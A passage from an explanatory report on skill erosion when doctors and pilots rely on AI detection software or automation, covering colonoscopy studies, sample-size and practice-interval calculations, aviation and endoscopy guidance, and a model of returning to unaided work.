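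This is the opposite of what we would expect from skill fade, but it comes from only six doctors. The reported interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the 6,000 examinations were independent. But results from the same doctor tend to be similar, because some doctors are more careful than others, and three careful doctors in one group could easily have produced the whole difference. Allowing for even a modest similarity widens the interval to roughly −6 to +16 points.

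### Comparing the designs

The three studies of qualified doctors asked somewhat different questions.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less so | One centre, no beginners |
| Finding counted | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, sized by the doctor | An adenoma |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI |
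| Exposure to AI | Three months | At least 100 examinations planned per doctor | Three years |
| Patients | Slightly younger and more often male afterwards | More with symptoms in the last phase | Matched between rooms, but not across years |
| Unaided result | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced) | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, since a habit might fade once the boxes were gone. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without the software, for much longer, and showed no decline. The amount of exposure doesn't explain the difference either. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about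 180 examinations with the software, while the Polish data include only about 39 per doctor, not counting the familiarisation period.

The Polish and Norwegian results may also be compatible. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Applied to a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval gives a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish interval, applied to a starting rate of 28.4%, gives a fall to between 17% and 26%. A true fall to 24% or 25% would fit both studies.

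Overlapping intervals do not prove that two results agree, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. This suggests a real difference but misses the usual 5% threshold. The comparison is also rough, because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps by size. The lack of a significant change in Norway therefore does not show that nothing changed, and the six-point drop in Poland may not be typical of AI use.

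### How many examinations a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of unaided examinations needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by luck, and 0.06 is the fall the hospital wants to detect. Smaller falls take far more data to detect. For a fall of three points instead of six, the hospital would need about 3,400 examinations per period.

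This formula treats every examination as independent. The intraclass correlation measures how much results from the same doctor resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If each doctor does 42 examinations per period, as the Polish doctors did on average before the change, and the correlation is 0.02, the requirement grows by this factor:

1 + (42 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.82

The hospital then needs about 1,490 examinations per period, from about 35 doctors. The 0.02 is an assumption, and at 0.05 the hospital would need about 2,500 examinations. It may need fewer if the same doctors work in both periods, because the steady differences between them cancel out, though any differences in how much skill they lose would not.

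By this standard the Polish study was small, with 795 and 648 examinations. When a small study finds a statistically significant effect, it tends to overstate the effect's size, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance. The Norwegian study was also smaller than its aim required. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,370. They later enlarged the study, and the experienced doctors performed more than 1,000 examinations in each phase. Ignoring clustering, that gave the study about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

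The samples are also too small to judge individual doctors this way. A doctor who finds adenomas in 12 of 42 patients has an observed rate of 29%, but the true rate could be from about 15% to 45%. Pedersen and colleagues counted three experienced doctors whose rates fell and three whose rates rose, which is what chance alone would tend to produce.

### A protocol for testing a unit

A unit that is about to adopt detection software can avoid most of the problems in these studies by planning the test first.

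1. Measure unaided performance before the software arrives, for at least as long as it takes to reach the required number of examinations. Record each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the withdrawal time, and the number of adenomas and serrated lesions found.
2. Find a control group of similar units that will adopt the software later, and draw lots to decide which go first. If detection falls in both groups, the cause is probably something they share, such as a change in referrals.
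3. After adoption, draw lots to choose which sessions run without the software, and have the system switch it off automatically. Doctors who can choose may turn it off for easy patients. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had the choice switched the software on in only 52% of examinations, so the unit should also log when it was actually on.
4. Keep the people who score the results from knowing whether the software was on. The endoscopist will always know, but the pathologist who identifies adenomas need not. Reviewers can also rate recordings of the unaided sessions from before and after adoption without knowing the dates.
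5. At the end of the test period, run several weeks of unaided sessions in a row. If detection is low at first and quickly recovers, the doctors had probably changed their habits. If it stays low, skill fade is more likely.
6. Write down the main measure, the analysis and the size of fall that would lead to action before looking at any results.

Software may make the fourth step easier. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a tool that assesses the quality of an examination from its footage. The unit would first have to check that the tool's scores agree with those of experienced reviewers.

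If half the sessions are unaided, as in Japan, the unit collects data quickly, but the doctors also get a lot of unaided practice, which may prevent the skill loss the test is meant to detect. The result would then be weak evidence about a hospital where the software is always on. Making one session in ten unaided is closer to normal use, but collecting 820 unaided examinations would then require 8,200 in total, which would take about 18 months at the pace of the four Polish centres after the change.

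A control group makes the test more convincing but also requires a larger sample, since the unit has to estimate two changes and compare them. Detecting a six-point difference between the changes takes about 1,700 unaided examinations per period in each group, or more than 3,000 with the same allowance for clustering. Few hospitals could manage this alone, so several would have to pool their results.

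A single hospital can still run a smaller test with recorded examinations. Before adopting the software, it shows each doctor clips without the software's boxes, only some of which contain a polyp, and asks them to point out anything suspicious. A year later it repeats the test with the same clips in a different order, or with a second set that other doctors have found equally hard. Because the clips are equally difficult both times, changes in the patients can't distort the result, and the hospital needs far fewer cases. However, the clips test only whether doctors recognise what is on the screen, so the hospital still has to check withdrawal times and how thoroughly doctors expose the lining in real examinations.

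## Keeping skills in practice and preparing for system failure

An organisation needs to keep the skills that let its people notice when a system has failed, take over from it, and teach their successors. Keeping every skill its systems have taken over would use up much of the time those systems save.

The list of takeover skills should be based on what the system does, not on what staff do now. The accountants would probably not have listed allocating depreciation differences, because the software had always done it. Someone who knows the system can go through its steps and ask who would do each one if the system stopped, and how soon.

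Noticing that a system has failed often takes a different skill from working without it. The Gettysburg's new watch needed to realise that a missing reply meant nothing that night before they could make good use of an aircraft's speed and height. An advisory group to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists navigation and failure recognition as skills that erode quickly without practice. Its evidence is the Boeing 747 simulator study, which could not measure how quickly these skills fade but is still a good reason to practise them first.

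Fewer people need to be able to teach a skill than to use it, but those who teach it have to train successors before they retire. If the last two people who can teach a skill will retire in five years, and learning it takes three, their successors have to start within two years.

### When a skill can lapse

Losing a skill can be a sensible trade-off. In their letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande and colleagues compare detection software with calculators and autopilots. They argue that where good evidence shows AI improves outcomes or efficiency, someone has to decide which tasks to hand over to it. Practice time is limited, and spending it on skills that nobody will need leaves less for those that will still be used.

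Letting a skill lapse is safe only if there is a dependable fallback and nobody needs the skill to supervise the system. The fallback may be a second system, another hospital or a delay, which is possible for many colonoscopies but not for landing an aircraft. A second system must also not share the first one's causes of failure. If two systems are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a network that causes all their failures, both are down for more than three and a half days a year.

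Whether people need a skill to supervise software that performs it depends on how they can check the result. Someone who has forgotten long division can check a quotient by multiplying. But the only way to check software that has found no polyps is to search the bowel, so a doctor who is responsible for the result has to stay good at searching. Van de Sande and colleagues accept this, and want doctors to keep "baseline vigilance" without AI as well as good judgement with it. They want hospitals to audit the two separately.

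The accounting firm met neither condition. Its accountants were legally responsible for reports they could no longer check, and the firm retired the software with nothing to replace the missing knowledge.

### Setting a practice interval

Suppose experts get 90% of cases right unaided and lose 1.5 percentage points for each month without practice. The lowest accuracy the organisation could accept during a breakdown is 80%. Tests of accuracy are imprecise, so the organisation adds a 3-point margin and acts when accuracy falls to 83%.

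Months until practice is due = (90 − 80 − 3) / 1.5 = 4.7

Practice is therefore due by about month four, when the experts should still be at 84%. Each input affects the result considerably, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Practice due after |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months |
| Accuracy falls by 2.5 points a month | 2.8 months |
| The expert starts at 86% | 2 months |
| The test has only 30 cases, so the allowance is 7 points | 2 months |
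| Each practice session restores only half of the lost accuracy | 2.3 months |

An allowance of 3 points is about one standard error for a test of 150 cases, so the test result will overstate an expert's true accuracy by more than the allowance about one time in six. An organisation that finds this too risky can double the allowance, which brings practice forward to 2.7 months.

The rate of skill loss is the hardest figure to get. Published averages mix very different tasks, so an organisation has to measure its own rate by testing people at the start and again after one, two and four months. The one-month test is there to catch early loss, since skill may drop quickly at first and then level off, which a straight line drawn from later results would hide. If people are still at 88% in month four, the practice interval can be longer.

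### Ways to practise

The main methods exercise different parts of a job, so most organisations will need more than one.

| Method | What it exercises best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sessions without the system | The whole job, on real cases | Patients or passengers go without the system's help, and emergencies rarely come up |
| Simulation | Rare and dangerous situations | It is expensive, and people expect something to go wrong |
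| Cases with known answers mixed into the work | Judging cases and getting feedback | It suits scans and records, but nobody can plant a polyp in a patient |
| Drills with degraded inputs | Noticing a fault and checking other sources | People may learn the drill instead of the skill |

The evidence that scheduled sessions preserve skill is indirect and conflicting. The Japanese and Polish doctors all kept doing some colonoscopies unaided, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. Neither study included doctors who had stopped working unaided, so neither can show whether the unaided sessions helped doctors preserve their skill.

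Simulation may do little good if the exercises are too familiar, as the 747 pilots' trouble with instrument faults suggests. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance on controlling an aircraft's path, the FAA notes that many required exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It suggests surprising pilots with tasks such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or help from controllers.

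The FAA also wants pilots to practise whole tasks. A pilot who takes over just before landing, with the aircraft already set up, shows that he can handle the controls but not that he can plan a descent. In another FAA example, the trim motor runs out of control and the crew cannot fix it. An exercise that stops once the crew has steadied the aircraft leaves out most of the work, because they still have to diagnose the fault, run the checklists, talk to controllers and land.

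Drills with degraded inputs can reuse the input changes from the acceptance test for sensor fusion. For example, an instructor can remove the more precise radar in a simulator without telling the crew, then record how long they take to notice, whether they check another source and whether they finish the task. The FAA recommends training on partial failures, including failed sensors, and on faults that no checklist covers. Crews should also know how rare such failures are in real work, as with training meant to correct overtrust.

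A takeover can go wrong even if everyone has the necessary skills. The FAA describes incidents in which both pilots ended up flying and neither was monitoring. It recommends a three-step handover. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original phrase and checks visually that the exchange has happened. Teams in other jobs could rehearse something similar for when a person takes over from a system.

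None of these results comes from a trial that assigned some experts to practise and others not to. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call for ways to reduce the loss in colonoscopy if further studies confirm it. A hospital that starts a practice programme could add to the evidence by randomly choosing which doctors begin first and testing everyone before the second group starts.

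### Aviation rules and guidance

The binding US rule covers rare manoeuvres in a simulator. Under the eCFR's *Pilots*, a section of the online federal regulations, airlines must train pilots by hand in:

- slow flight
- flight without reliable airspeed readings
- an instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from upsets, in which the aircraft is at an extreme angle or speed
- recovery from a bounced landing

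Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall with an instructor. All of this training must take place in a Level C or D full flight simulator, the two most realistic grades. The FAA published the rule in the Federal Register on 12 November 2013 as *Qualification Service and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). Pilots already qualified on 12 March 2019 had 12 months to complete their first recurrent training, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

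The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires pilots to have completed the recurrent training within the 24 calendar months before they serve. That is a long gap for a problem like unreliable airspeed, which few pilots meet on real flights and which the 747 pilots handled badly. An airline could test pilots halfway through the 24 months to find out whether the gap is too long.

The FAA has guidance but no binding rule on hand flying during real flights. It issued the guidance on 21 November 2022 and still lists it as active. The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the whole flight. It also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, since each combination leaves them with different tasks. The captain decides when this practice is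 appropriate, after considering the weather, traffic, time of day, crew experience and condition of the aircraft.

The FAA advises against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. It also opposes quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they are "based on validated scientific evidence". An airline could gather that evidence by measuring how quickly its pilots lose skill, as in the example above. The FAA also asks airlines to provide practice for the extra pilots on long flights, who may get few chances to fly by hand, and for pilots returning from an absence.

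The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, first issued in April 2013 and revised on 23 June 2025, encourages hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA suggests extensive hand flying, but recommends that airlines carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise with passengers on board and describe them in their manuals. These recommendations are not mandatory either. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

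EASA also asks airlines to use flight data to check whether hand flying leads to more or larger deviations from normal precision. This helps airlines judge the drawbacks of practice, but it is a poor test of whether pilots are keeping the skills most at risk, such as navigation.

### Guidance for endoscopists

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) published its first curriculum for using AI on 3 December 2025. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements, with the share of voters who agreed:

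1. Clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy (93%).
2. They need to understand the basic concepts of AI (90%).
3. Educational programmes should include practical training on approved systems (99%).
4. Endoscopists should know about biases such as automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion (93%).
5. Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions (97%).
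6. Units should monitor performance, for example the adenoma detection rate, before, during and after they introduce AI (92%).

The last statement is the most useful for detecting skill fade, because it requires a baseline. Mori and colleagues add that a unit may consider withdrawing the software if it sees unwanted effects. They also suggest a "washout period" without AI might be needed to observe its influence on doctors' own ability. But none of the six statements recommends unaided practice for experienced doctors, and the curriculum sets no interval for testing them.

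These statements rest on expert opinion, and high agreement does not make up for the lack of evidence. Mori and colleagues could not formally grade the evidence because there were no prospective studies. They add that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, had tested training to improve how people interact with AI. The curriculum is not a legal standard of care.

### What practice costs patients and passengers

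If the system improves results, practising without it on real patients will mean worse results for some of them. Suppose a doctor does 500 colonoscopies a year, and the software raises her detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the randomised trials. If she does 50 of them unaided for practice, she will find adenomas in about four fewer patients.

A doctor who searches less well may find less even with the software on, so the benefit of practice depends on more than breakdowns. Suppose practice prevents a six-point fall in her unaided detection rate. If the software fails for ten examinations a year, she finds adenomas in only 0.6 more patients. Breakdowns alone would justify the practice only if they affected about 67 examinations a year. But if practice also prevents a drop of even one point in her rate in the other 440 examinations, she finds adenomas in another 4.4 patients,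 which is enough to justify the practice.

Nobody knows whether that one-point drop is realistic. The software's benefit is also uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply that many observational studies have found none. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so their patients would have lost little or nothing if the doctors had practised without it.

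A hospital can also let doctors practice without AI while patients still benefit from it. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then look at the AI's marks. During a colonoscopy, a colleague could watch a second screen where the software draws boxes around possible polyps, and point out any the doctor misses before she moves on. But a doctor who knows a colleague is watching the boxes may search less carefully, so her results in these sessions may not match her results when she works alone.

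Simulators let pilots practise the dangerous parts of flying without passengers. Practising on real flights probably adds little risk in good weather and light traffic, since the 747 pilots were nearly as precise by hand as on autopilot. It could add much more risk in busy airspace, where hand flying takes attention away from other tasks.

### Why returning to unaided work can be hard

An organisation that has let a skill lapse may later want it back. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when a whole group would return to unaided work, but does not fit the model to any data.

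Each person in the model either works unaided or uses AI. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work with AI has a fixed value, b, whoever does it. Skill rises towards 1 with unaided practice and falls towards 0 with AI use. From time to time, people compare themselves with a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy one who is doing better.

In a group of experts who all have a skill of 1, AI spreads only if b is greater than 1. If a group has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, a person who goes back to unaided work produces almost nothing of value at first, so few colleagues copy her and she may soon give up. If she continues for a time t, her skill reaches 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of relearning. Unaided work spreads only if her average skill over the time she works unaided is greater than b.

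The speed at which people lost their skill does not affect this condition, because they have already lost it. What matters is how much a person can relearn before giving up. When people pay little attention to results in choosing whom to copy, the condition for a return is:

b < ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = 2λ / (how often people reconsider)

If people reconsider once a week and λ is 0.2 per week, then ρ is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.29. In Lambiotte's main case, where results matter more, the threshold is 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49. When b is between the threshold and 1, a group keeps whichever habit it already has. For example, if b is 0.6, a group that has lost its skills will stay with AI, even though experts working unaided would produce work worth 1.

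The faster skills erode, the easier it is to fall into this trap. Lambiotte simulated a temporary rise in b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might cause, with some random switching. When people reconsidered their choice weekly, a 15-week rise had no lasting effect, but after a 17-week rise the group stayed with AI in every run. When skills eroded four times as fast, the critical length of the rise fell from about 16 weeks to 11.

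The model assumes that people are identical and free to choose, but employers in hospitals and aviation can order staff to practise. More importantly, the main version assumes that AI is worth the same to everyone, so it ignores the value of an expert who catches the system's errors. The model's thresholds therefore can't be used as a guide to any real workplace.

The argument about relearning is still useful for planning. At a relearning rate of 0.2 per week, someone with no skill would take about eight weeks to reach 80% of full skill, or about four weeks at twice that rate. An organisation can measure its own rate by retraining a few people whose skill has lapsed. If it plans to rely on retraining after a breakdown, its fallback has to last at least as long as the retraining takes. Written procedures, recorded cases and a few instructors who have stayed in practice should all shorten that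 time.

### Trainees who have never worked unaided

A practice interval is no use to a trainee who has never worked unaided. She first needs teaching and a standard to reach.

The ESGE requires basic competence from anyone who uses AI, but makes no recommendation on when to introduce it in training, because there is too little evidence. In their letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. They recommend periodic sessions without AI, structured tests of competence, and extra teaching on serrated polyps and early cancers. Kopylov also co-wrote the ESGE curriculum, which does not call for sessions without AI.

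In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) argue against withholding AI from trainees. They compare it to a device that shows the endoscope's position inside the body. They say trainees learn to combine its display with what they see and feel, and can adapt when it is absent. They also suggest simulated cases in which the trainee and the AI disagree. But their only evidence that early use may help is one cohort study, apparently the Polish comparison of six doctors. The comparison with a position display is also inexact, because software that draws a box around a polyp does part of the task the trainee has to learn.

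Leaving trainees to choose when to use AI seems unwise. *AI as Teammate* cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools, although 97.1% had received no formal teaching about them. In another study it cites, 157 first-year students took histories from virtual patients and examined them, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. A student who thinks she has mastered a task has little reason to practise it without help. The paper proposes deciding for each learner and each task whether AI should do the work, support the learner's own reasoning or not be used. It reports no test of this framework, but a supervisor could apply the idea by asking a trainee to explain an AI-written note without looking at it.

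Before trainees use AI routinely, a hospital could require them to reach a set standard without it, based on what earlier trainees achieved unaided. Those who reach the standard can then join the same practice programme as everyone else.

Unaided sessions may harm trainees' patients more than those of experienced doctors. With the software on, the less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in seven or eight more patients in every 100. A supervisor who watches the software's boxes on a separate screen could preserve much of that benefit by pointing out a missed polyp before the trainee moves on. The trainee would still have searched unaided, and would learn at once what she had overlooked.
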